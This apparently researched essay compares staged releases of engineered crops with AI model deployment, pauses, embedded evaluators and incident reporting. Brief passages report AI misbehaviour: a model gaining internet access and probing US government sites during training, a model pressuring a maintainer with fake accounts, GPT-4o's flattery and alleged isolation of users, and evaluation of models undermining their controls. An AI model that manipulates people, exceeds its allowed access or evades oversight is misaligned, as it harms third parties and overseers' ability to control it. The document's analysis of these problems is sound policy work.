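New models also arrive close together. On September 11, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) described the demand for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had already launched. Seventeen days later, OpenAI said it was holding back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, according to *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026). If a developer replaces its model every two months, a harm that takes a year to notice is discovered about six models later. The developer then has to work out whether the evidence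 still applies to the model people are using.

### Access, regular use and dependence

Having an account, using the software every week and being unable to do a job without it are different kinds of exposure that grow at different speeds. A company can give all its staff a chatbot in an afternoon, but redesigning the work around it and deciding who checks its output may take years. So the number of users can rise quickly while most organizations hardly change.

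Different harms depend on different kinds of exposure. A fraudster needs only access to a model, perhaps for an hour. A model that flatters people mostly harms those who talk to it often. People lose a skill only after they stop practicing it, so slow change in workplaces delays both that harm and the evidence of it.

Overall user numbers can also make dependence hard to see. If ChatGPT had about 800 million users in January 2026, the 0.1% who still chose GPT-4o each day were about 800,000 people.

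Crop statistics are easier to interpret because a farmer who plants a field with engineered soybean uses it on that land for the whole season.

### Insects that stopped dying

Pest resistance is the best-measured slow harm from engineered crops. Bruce Tabashnik of the University of Arizona told The Scientist that when Bt crops went on sale in 1996, nobody knew how quickly pests would become resistant (*Insects Are Increasingly Evolving Resistance to Genetically Modified Crops*). Some models had predicted resistance in as little as three years.

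Tabashnik and colleagues (2023), in *Global Patterns of Insect Resistance to Transgenic Bt Crops*, reviewed the first 25 years. They counted 73 cases, where a case is the response of one pest species in one country to one Bt protein, and sorted them into three groups:

- In 26 cases, the pest had "practical resistance". This means that more than half of the insects in a population were resistant and people had reported that the crop was working less well. There had been only three such cases in 2005.
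- In 17 cases, insects had become genetically less susceptible, but there was no evidence yet that the crop was failing.
- In 30 cases, the insects were as susceptible as ever.

The resistant populations belonged to 11 species, nine moths and two beetles, in seven countries. *Global Patterns of Insect Resistance to Bt Crops* (Tabashnik, 2025) reports that cases of practical resistance had reached 30 by 2022.

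The Genetic Literacy Project (2017) reports that in the 16 cases known by 2016, pests had taken just over five years on average to develop practical resistance to Bt crops. That average excludes pests that hadn't adapted, including some that had been eating Bt crops for 20 years. The European corn borer, which the first Bt maize was designed to kill, took more than two decades to develop resistance. *Benefits, concerns, and sustainable alternatives to genetically modified crops* dates the first public report of its resistance to May 2019, in Canada.

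If a problem takes five years to appear, a product that doubles every 29 months, as Bt maize did, grows roughly fourfold in that time. At ChatGPT's later rate, it would grow more than 200 times, so nearly everyone who would ever use it would be using it before the problem appeared.

Weeds adapted quickly too. In 2000, farmers in Delaware found that glyphosate no longer killed horseweed in some soybean fields where they had relied on it alone to control weeds for about three years. Mark VanGessel published the finding in 2001. By then, glyphosate-tolerant soybean's share of US soybean land had grown nearly tenfold from its first-year level, which Ag Equipment Intelligence put at 7% in 1996. Palmer amaranth, a much more damaging weed, had become resistant in Georgia's cotton fields by the mid-2000s.

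With both insects and weeds, harm came sooner because the crops were widely adopted. The more land farmers planted with Bt maize or sprayed with glyphosate, the greater the advantage to any insect or weed that could survive there. The formula above assumes that D and L are independent, so its results are too optimistic for harms that come sooner the more a release spreads.

### How a refuge works

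Regulators foresaw insect resistance to Bt crops and planned to slow it with refuges. These are areas of ordinary plants that farmers grow near the Bt crop so that susceptible insects survive.

In the simplest case, one gene controls resistance, and each insect has two copies of it. If the Bt crop makes enough of the protein, an insect survives on it only when both copies are resistant. Resistant copies are rare at first, so hardly any insects have two. When a survivor leaves the Bt field, it will almost certainly mate with one of the many susceptible insects from the refuge. Their offspring have only one resistant copy each, so they die on the Bt crop.

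Suppose one gene copy in 1,000 is resistant, so that one insect in a million has two resistant copies. Of 100 million insects, 5 million hatch in a refuge that covers 5% of the land, and all of them survive. On the Bt crop, only the 95 or so with two resistant copies survive. In the next generation, the resistant share of copies has risen only from 0.1% to 0.102%. The rise speeds up later, and resistant copies become the majority after about 58 generations, or nearly 12 years for a pest that breeds five times a year. With a 20% refuge, this would take about 50 years. With no refuge, only about 100 insects would survive, and they and all their offspring would be fully resistant.

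The dose of protein matters just as much. If one in ten insects with a single resistant copy survived on the Bt crop, the resistant share would almost triple in one generation, even with the 5% refuge.

Field results agree with the theory in broad terms. Tabashnik compares how the pink bollworm, a cotton pest, fared in three countries:

- In India, refuges were scarce, and the insect became resistant to both proteins in the local Bt cotton in less than ten years. *Global Patterns of Resistance to Bt Crops Highlighting Pink Bollworm* (2019) says that Indian farmers now need other tactics, such as shortening the cotton season and destroying what is left of the plants after harvest.
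- In China, resistance rose while refuges were scarce and fell when they became more common. A fall is possible because resistance often has a cost. Carrière and Tabashnik (2023), in *Fitness Costs and Incomplete Resistance Associated with Delayed Evolution of Practical Resistance*, looked at how badly resistant insects do on ordinary plants, and found that pests paying a lower cost were more likely to have defeated a Bt crop.
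- In the United States, refuges held resistance off for ten years. Arizona then released 11.4 billion sterile moths over its cotton fields, and in 2018 the government declared the insect eradicated.

Cotton's other main caterpillar pests are harder to control, because the first Bt cotton didn't kill them reliably enough to meet the high-dose condition. American rules allowed a refuge as small as 4%, and the corn earworm was resistant by 2002. Australia required a 70% refuge, and its two related pests were still susceptible in 2004. Australian growers then switched entirely to cotton with two Bt proteins. American growers planted one-protein and two-protein cotton side by side for eight years, which gave the earworm a chance to adapt to one protein at a time, and it eventually became resistant to both. The pests are different species in the two countries, so refuge size may not explain the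 whole difference.

A farmer who plants a refuge loses some of the harvest, while everyone who grows the crop benefits, so individual farmers have a reason to skip it. *Extended Sentinel Monitoring of Helicoverpa zea Resistance to Cry and Vip3Aa Toxins* explains that this is why the US Environmental Protection Agency makes resistance plans a condition of selling Bt crops. The agency had no comparable requirement for glyphosate when horseweed became resistant.

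### Fast and slow harms from AI

OpenAI noticed GPT-4o's flattery in two days because millions of people could see it in their own conversations. Users' dependence on the same model became obvious only when OpenAI took it away, after it had been the default for 451 days. At ChatGPT's later growth rate, its number of users would have grown almost fourfold over those 15 months.

Lost skills may take even longer to detect. In *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish clinics that had begun using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies around the end of 2021. Doctors working without the AI found precancerous growths in 28.4% of patients before it was introduced and in 22.4% in the three months afterwards. Something else may have changed in the clinics at the same time, and a tool that highlights growths on a screen differs from a chatbot. But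 if the AI was responsible, the harm developed within months and took more than three years to reach the medical literature. Most of that delay was the time people took to notice the harm, which they can shorten.

A controlled experiment can greatly shorten the time before harm shows. In *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* (2024), Bastani and colleagues gave some of nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students a chatbot while they practiced mathematics. Those with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better in practice than students without one, then 17% worse in an exam where nobody had it. A version designed to give hints largely avoided this loss. The experiment took only one school term to find an effect that might have taken years to show up in ordinary exam results, if it showed up at all.

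Experiments like this work for harms that begin soon after people start using a product. They can't give early warning of a harm that takes years to develop, such as a profession training too few beginners because AI does the work they used to learn from.

### Slower spread or faster detection

Most American maize and soybean farmers plant once a year, so a new variety spreads in annual jumps. If use doubles every year and a harm shows six months after planting, use does not grow in the meantime, because the next planting has not happened yet. The formula for smooth growth would wrongly show use growing by a factor of 1.4. With StarLink maize, news of the problem came in September, and its maker stopped selling the seed well before spring.

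AI models can spread without waiting for a planting season, as crops must, though a shortage of computers can slow the spread of hosted models. In September 2026, OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month ChatGPT plan because GPT-6 Astra was using so much capacity. It would be unwise to rely on such accidental delays, since the company will buy more computers as soon as it can.

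Detecting harm sooner takes extra resources. Crop scientists plant sentinel plots of Bt sweet corn to catch resistance in the corn earworm early. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI tightened the monitoring of its models after the break-in, using about 20% extra computing. That is a substantial increase, and this kind of monitoring gives earlier warning only of bad behavior by the model, not of harms such as a doctor losing a skill.

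### The pauses of 2026

AI companies have also tried pausing. In August 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had halted reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the halt to the Hugging Face break-in and to early evidence that its coming Astra model might reach the level of hacking ability the company calls critical. OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs.

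OpenAI paused training again in September, after another model gained limited internet access while being trained. OpenAI said this pause ended on October 1, after 11 days. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that the company expected to need more pauses in future.

Neither pause was meant to slow the spread of models already on sale. 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) notes that ChatGPT and the API stayed available as usual in September. A pause in training delays the next model, which gives people a little longer to learn about the current one. Two weeks is long enough to repair a leaking test environment but far too short for a slow harm to appear.

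### Amodei's waiting period

In November 2026 Amodei proposed a longer wait as part of an outline for a federal law. Under his plan, a company that had trained a significantly more capable model would have to wait before using it to help build the next one. The recommended wait is 60 to 90 days (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, 2026). The aim is to control recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build better models, which in turn build even better ones.

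Even if training a new model took no time, a 90-day wait for each one would allow only about four generations a year, and a 60-day wait about six. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself, which would allow 26. That would hardly limit a runaway process, though Amodei calls the 14-day wait an experiment and says it may get longer.

The wait doesn't restrict the public release of a model, so on its own it wouldn't reduce the number of people exposed to a slow harm. It only loosely resembles the speed limit in Koh and Sanguanmoo's theorem, which caps the scale of use. Two of Amodei's other measures are closer to that cap. His outline also includes capability thresholds that would block the training or deployment of models without matching safeguards, according to *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026). And Anthropic has paused the general release of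 new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse, according to *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026).

Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a pause made little sense in 2023, because researchers could learn little about dangerous models from the weak ones available then. He thinks they can learn more now, and that an extra year or two of studying today's models could greatly reduce the risk. Anthropic also delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks. It says the delay helped it find and fix more than 18,000 security problems, which was useful work that did not require releasing anything.

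David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan regulatory capture, meaning rules that protect the companies they are supposed to restrain (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). He had already argued in September that AI companies don't need the government's permission to slow down (Bolt, 2026, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*).

He is right that a company can stop by itself, since OpenAI and Anthropic both did. But a company that waited 90 days alone might lose its whole lead, which probably helps explain why Anthropic chose 14 days. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei's remark that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A law would impose the same wait on every American company near the frontier.

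Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial racing makes the risks worse, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. Karpf also notes that Anthropic was in the lead when Amodei, its chief executive, asked everyone to slow down. If all the leading companies had to wait equally long, they would tend to stay in their current order.

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the plan asks for too little. Amodei hopes that Anthropic's example will lead other companies to improve their safety practices, but Mowshowitz considers even Anthropic's practices badly inadequate. He doubts that spreading them justifies the speed Anthropic adds to the race.

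Waiting could also reduce the United States' lead over China. Trump said in September that the country would not be "putting on brakes" because it was ahead and meant to stay there. Parekh relays Amodei's estimate that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If each 90-day wait delayed the next model by 90 days, three waits would add up to nine months and could use up most of that lead. The real loss would be smaller, because researchers could keep working with older models during each wait.

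### What waiting costs

Waiting also harms the people a technology would have helped. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. Eradicating the pink bollworm depended on Bt cotton. Tabashnik estimates that the eradication saved American farmers $192 million from 2014 to 2019 and cut insecticide use on cotton by 82%.

A rough calculation suggests when waiting is worthwhile. Suppose a million people use a new product, and the number of users would double every month until it reached a billion. Suppose also that the product has a one in ten chance of being harmful, and that any harm would show after six months, even in a small group. The developer could hold the number of users at a million for those six months.

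If the product is harmful, holding it back prevents about 85 million user-months of harm. If it is safe, nearly a billion people get it six months late and together lose about 6 billion user-months of benefit. Given the odds of each, holding it back makes sense only if a month of harm is more than 600 times as bad as a month of benefit is good.

Now suppose the harm takes 15 months to show. Without a hold, the product would have reached all billion users five months before anyone knew of the harm. Holding back would prevent about 6.5 billion user-months of harm if the product was harmful, but lose about 15 billion user-months of benefit if it was safe. For the hold to be worthwhile, a month of harm would then need to be only about 21 times as bad as a month of benefit is good.

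The longer wait is easier to justify, even though it has greater downsides, because harm that is slow to show affects many more people before anyone notices it. The calculation assumes that the harm stops when the developer withdraws the product. If it continues, the case for waiting is even stronger.

The calculation also assumes that a small group would reveal the harm, which wouldn't have been true for Bt resistance. Insects evolve resistance where farmers plant the crop widely, so if planting had been limited to small plots for five years, farmers would have lost five years of benefits and learned little about resistance.

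Withholding a release from a small part of the population is a much smaller burden than making everyone wait. If a developer released a new model to all but a random tenth of its users, and made that tenth wait a year, researchers could compare the two groups for lost skills or growing dependence. Unlike a farmer's refuge, the comparison group wouldn't slow the harm to everyone else. The method would work only for a hosted model, and only if people in the comparison group didn't switch to a competitor's model.

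## Who measures, who decides and who consents

Recalls and pauses help only if someone notices the problem in time. The last of the four premises behind iterative deployment is that someone observes what a release does and acts on it. To tell what a release has caused, researchers need to know the conditions before it, or compare people or fields that have the technology with similar ones that don't. They also need access, and some of them should have nothing to gain from the answer.

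### Monitoring crops after they go on sale

Under the EU's 2001 directive, a company that sells an engineered crop must monitor it after release. The company has to check specific predictions from its risk assessment, such as how quickly pests will become resistant (case-specific monitoring), and look for effects that nobody predicted (general surveillance). Consent to sell the crop lasts at most ten years, and the company must submit its monitoring results to renew it.

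For the Bt maize grown in Spain and Portugal, the company collects corn borers and checks that the Bt protein still kills them. It also surveys growers about how the maize compared with ordinary maize, including any unusual pests, weeds or wildlife. This comparison relies largely on farmers' memories. A farmer would notice a new pest, but probably not a harmless moth becoming rarer in the hedge. The European Food Safety Authority has repeatedly asked for more sensitive methods.

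The time limit hasn't worked as expected either. The EU approved this maize in 1998, and the company applied to renew the approval in 2007. More than a decade later, officials still hadn't decided, and farmers kept planting it because the old approval stays valid while the renewal is pending.

Monitoring in the United States is less extensive. EPA requires plans for managing insect resistance to Bt crops, but the Department of Agriculture generally stops tracking crops once it has deregulated them. GAO reported in 2008 that the three agencies responsible for engineered crops had no coordinated program to check whether crops on the market were causing harm.

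### The scientists who couldn't study the seed

University scientists can fill some of these gaps, but only if they can get the seed. In February 2009, a group of 26 public-sector scientists who studied maize insects complained to EPA that seed licenses were preventing their research. Buyers of engineered seed had to sign an agreement not to use it for research without the company's approval. The scientists said nobody could legally do truly independent research on many important questions about the crops. The New York Times reported that they had withheld their names because they feared the companies would cut them off.

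The complaint had some effect. The American Seed Trade Association drew up principles for research later that year, and large seed companies signed blanket agreements that let university scientists study seed already on sale without asking permission for each experiment. In 2011 Aaron Gassmann and colleagues at Iowa State University reported that western corn rootworms in some Iowa fields had become resistant to a Bt maize, the kind of result a seed company has little reason to look for.

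The agreements are voluntary, though, and mainly cover seed already on the market, so most outside researchers can begin only after the release. They may also need the nearly identical variety without the added gene, which sometimes only the company has.

### What eating GM food for decades has established

Restricted access matters less when many groups with different interests have studied the same question, as they have with the safety of GM food. Ludlow, Falck-Zepeda and Smyth describe two EU reviews of 131 research projects in *Risk-appropriate, science-based innovation regulations are important*. The projects involved more than 500 research groups and cost over €500 million, and both reviews concluded that genetic modification was no riskier than conventional breeding. Ludlow and her co-authors want lighter regulation, but the EU funded this research while restricting GM crops, so it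 had no obvious reason to favor them.

In 2016 a committee of the US National Academies reviewed more than 900 publications and found no substantiated evidence that the GM foods on sale were less safe than non-GM foods. The committee also compared disease trends in North America, where people had eaten GM foods since the mid-1990s, with those in western Europe, where people had eaten very little of them. It found no pattern linking GM food to cancer, obesity, kidney disease, food allergies or the other conditions it examined.

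This is good evidence against a large effect but weak evidence against a small one, as the committee recognized when it discussed how hard subtle or long-term effects are to detect. Suppose a disease strikes one American in a thousand each year, and GM food raises the rate by 5%. That would mean about 17,000 extra cases a year in a population of 340 million. Comparing countries wouldn't reveal them, because diet, smoking and medical care make much larger differences. Researchers couldn't easily compare Americans with one another either, since for most of this period American food carried no GM label and few people knew how much they had eaten.

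The evidence also covers only what people ate, which was mostly four crops with two traits. Ludlow and colleagues count more than 4,400 official risk assessments by the end of 2019 and write that every credible one found GM crops no riskier than other crops. That is reassuring about the crops assessed, but a plant with a new protein would still need its own tests, as StarLink did.

Similarly, years of ordinary chatbot use make it unlikely that those particular models cause large, fast and visible harm, but they do not rule out small or slow harms.

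### Who can see how people use AI

The developer of a hosted model has far better data than a seed company, because it can examine conversations as they happen. Anthropic's *voluntary commitments* include updating its usage policy and detection methods as it learns how people use its models. OpenAI relies on such data even more for harmful manipulation. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* says the company is still working out how to assess this risk, and that monitoring after launch may address it better than testing beforehand.

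For that risk, then, OpenAI depends directly on the fourth premise, and what it finds will depend on what it looks for. It describes harmful manipulation mainly as influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns. The framework is about severe harm, such as a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes a billion dollars in losses. This description would not fit well a model that slowly isolated one lonely user after another, as the lawsuits over GPT-4o allege.

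Conversation records are also incomplete. They can show that a student asked for an essay, but not whether she learned less than a classmate who wrote his own. Outside researchers can measure learning, as Bastani and colleagues did with Turkish students, but they usually can't see the records. Finding out which uses reduce learning would require combining the records with such measurements.

Outsiders who want to test a hosted model can face a problem much like the entomologists'. In 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues argued that AI companies' terms of service discouraged independent safety research, because a company could suspend the account of anyone who tried to make its model misbehave. They asked the companies to promise not to punish good-faith research.

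Open weights roughly reverse this. Anyone can repeat someone else's test or publish an embarrassing result without asking permission. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, now chief policy officer at Hugging Face, has pointed out that reproducing a test may require the weights. But the developer can't see what people do with the copies they run themselves. It can count downloads, and a company that rents out computers may know something about its own customers, but nobody can see all the ways the model is used. Releasing weights therefore teaches people a great deal about the model but much less about its use, which is what OpenAI says release is needed to reveal.

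### Evaluators inside the companies

In the fall of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting some outside evaluators work on their premises. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Anthropic said it couldn't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it was commercially sensitive or could help malicious people. METR would look at the evidence and publish its conclusions.

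Six METR employees now have access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require them to remove certain categories of information, and it decides which information qualifies.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how much that last power matters. METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could speed up other AI developers. That may be a real safety concern, since a faster race leaves everyone less time for precautions, but a company protecting its lead would give the same reason.

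Still, METR was able to disagree publicly with its host, Anthropic. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed little risk of catastrophe, but METR thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR's terms were better than those the maize scientists had in 2009, and better than its own earlier ones. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review, although Anthropic removed nothing.

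OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four evaluators in November: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine the controls on them. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unflattering. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

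According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce will have only six weeks of access, and OpenAI decides whether to grant more. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. It is taking no payment and will give its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), several researchers say the program doesn't provide the employee-like access that Sam Altman promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the evaluators seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such evaluations exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects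 to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the program but agrees that it falls short of Altman's promise. He also thinks Goodfire's part looks much like contract work, because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

That matters if evaluators are supposed to have no stake in the result. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), signed by more than 100 people, calls for evaluators to have full editorial control and no other significant business with the company they examine. Even an honest evaluator could fail to meet those conditions.

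Ajeya Cotra (2026) doubts that better terms would be enough. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* argues that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, so it is premature to talk of "auditing" companies. An accountant's verdict is useful even when a company's books stay private, because other accountants would check them in much the same way. If METR and another evaluator might interpret the same evidence differently, outsiders need to see it.

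Evaluators also have to finish in time for someone to act. METR's doubts about the models of July 15 appeared on November 5, nearly four months later. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI governance research group GovAI, recommends continuous assessment, reports at least every quarter and a clear way to raise urgent concerns. OpenAI's principles for assessors include time to fix problems before publication, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). This delay is sensible for a flaw that criminals could exploit, but harder to justify for a finding that a company has misjudged a risk.

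Anthropic compares its evaluators to the bank examiners who work inside large banks. Those examiners work for a government agency that can order the bank to change what it does, whereas METR can only publish its findings.

None of the four evaluators has the job of finding out what ChatGPT does to the people who use it. OpenAI's first assessments concentrate on training and internal use, where its worst incidents of 2026 began. The evaluators may make these earlier stages of a release safer, but once the public is using a model, OpenAI still does most of the observing itself.

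### Duties to report incidents

Lawmakers have started to require some reporting. Under the EU's AI Act, providers of the most capable general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk", must report serious incidents without undue delay. The EU's voluntary code of practice adds deadlines for a first report, which range from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to fifteen for certain other serious harms, with ten for a death. California gives developers of the largest models 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

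These rules work best for sudden events with an obvious cause. California's definition mostly requires a death, an injury or a catastrophe, so the July break-in at Hugging Face might not have counted. If doctors gradually lost skill, there would be no date from which to count the 15 days. The EU's rule for crops is broader, because a seed company must report new information about a risk even if nobody has been hurt.

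A developer also can't report what it never hears about, which is a serious limitation for open-weight models. California partly allows for this by accepting reports from the public.

### Release as an experiment on society

If people can learn some of a technology's risks only by releasing it, the release is a kind of experiment on the public. The German sociologists Wolfgang Krohn and Johannes Weyer made this argument in *Society as a Laboratory* (1994). They observed that scientists and engineers often test their theories by putting a technology into use, because no laboratory can reproduce the conditions that matter. The risks of research then fall on people who never agreed to take part.

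Medical researchers deal with this by asking for informed consent, but nobody can inform people about a risk that nobody has discovered. Requiring consent from everyone affected would also give each person a veto over what the others may do. The Dutch philosopher Ibo van de Poel therefore proposed a broader set of 16 conditions in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (2016). Several concern harm, such as whether there is another reasonable way to get the knowledge, whether someone is monitoring the results, and whether the people in charge are able and willing to stop. Others concern the subjects, who should be informed, have some influence over the experiment and be able to leave it. Democratically legitimate bodies should approve the experiment, and vulnerable people should have extra protection.

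The release of engineered mosquitoes in Burkina Faso in August 2025 did fairly well by these standards. Target Malaria had worked up to it in steps and had the villages' agreement, and the government was able to stop the project. Laboratory work couldn't have shown how the insects would behave outdoors. But villagers who objected could opt out only by leaving the village, because the mosquitoes weren't confined. The country was also under military rule, so democratic approval wasn't possible.

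OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which made the model flatter users, met different conditions. The company could reverse the update, but it could have learned about the flattery without releasing it, by testing for it. OpenAI admitted afterwards that it hadn't proactively announced the update, because it expected the change to be subtle. Users could stop using ChatGPT, but they had little reason to if they didn't know it had changed. Nobody outside the company had to approve the update, and it also went to people in a mental health crisis, for whom a model that endorses every doubt is most dangerous.

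OpenAI could fix much of this with little effort, for example by announcing each change and letting users keep the previous version for a month. Villagers in Burkina Faso could not have had such a choice. These steps would not help people who are affected by a model without using it. The software maintainer whom Claude Mythos 5 pressured with fake accounts had not agreed to be involved, and AISI couldn't have asked for the maintainer's consent because it hadn't planned the attack.

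Van de Poel's condition about other ways of learning also becomes harder to meet as tests improve. OpenAI can now replay old conversations through a new model, so it has less excuse for discovering common faults after launch.

### Why Europe rejected GM crops

AI developers also have a selfish reason to care about consent, because a technology can satisfy most scientists and still lose a market if the public doesn't trust it. *Genetically Modified Organisms*, which Andrew Grotto published in 2019, uses GM crops as a precautionary tale about this. It opens by describing them, in terms that could also fit AI, as a marvel of engineering that most scientists consider safe but some commentators fear could cause a planet-wide catastrophe.

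The loss in Europe was large. Ludlow and colleagues note that Spain and Portugal are the only EU countries that still grow GM crops. They blame precautionary regulation for the fall in the EU's share of the world's agricultural research spending, from a third in 1995 to under 8% in 2014. But their source for the fall is a pesticide industry page about chemical products, so it may show little about GM crops. In 2006 the World Trade Organization ruled against the EU's moratorium because it caused undue delay, without deciding whether the crops were safe.

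On this account, activists and politicians frightened the public away from a safe product. Others think people distrusted GM crops because nobody had consulted them or given them a choice. Ludlow and colleagues themselves mention that the scientists who wrote the first safety guidelines in the 1970s chose to leave out moral and ethical objections. Someone who objected to companies owning seeds could then get a hearing only by claiming the seeds were unsafe.

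British shoppers provide some evidence for the second view. From 1996 two supermarket chains sold tomato paste made from GM tomatoes, with a clear label and a lower price, and it sold very well for a while. That fall the first American GM soybeans arrived already mixed with ordinary ones, and ended up unlabeled in many processed foods. Opposition grew over the next few years, and the supermarkets withdrew the paste. The timing was also bad, because in March 1996 the British government had admitted that "mad cow disease" had probably killed people, after years of assuring the public that beef was safe. In focus groups in five European countries, Claire Marris and colleagues (2001) found that people didn't demand zero risk but doubted that the authorities would be honest about mistakes, and often cited the beef scandal.

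Britain eventually consulted the public in a 2003 debate called *GM Nation?*, which drew about 37,000 responses. Most were hostile, though people with strong opinions were the most likely to reply. The organizers also recruited small groups of people who had taken little interest before, and many of their doubts hardened as they learned more. This counts against the idea that people simply needed more information. But the debate ended three months before the results of the Farm Scale Evaluations came out, so it was unlikely to persuade people that their views and the evidence would be weighed together.

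Poor consultation can't be the whole explanation, because Americans weren't consulted much either, and they ate the same soybeans without a label. Good consultation also doesn't guarantee acceptance. Target Malaria spent years talking to villagers in Burkina Faso and still lost its permission to work there.

Most ChatGPT users chose to use it, as British shoppers chose to buy GM tomato paste. People whose employer, doctor or insurer has started using AI are more like the shoppers who found GM soybeans already in their food. If distrust comes mainly from having no choice, it will probably build up first among people who didn't choose AI, and a company that surveys only its own users will miss the early signs.
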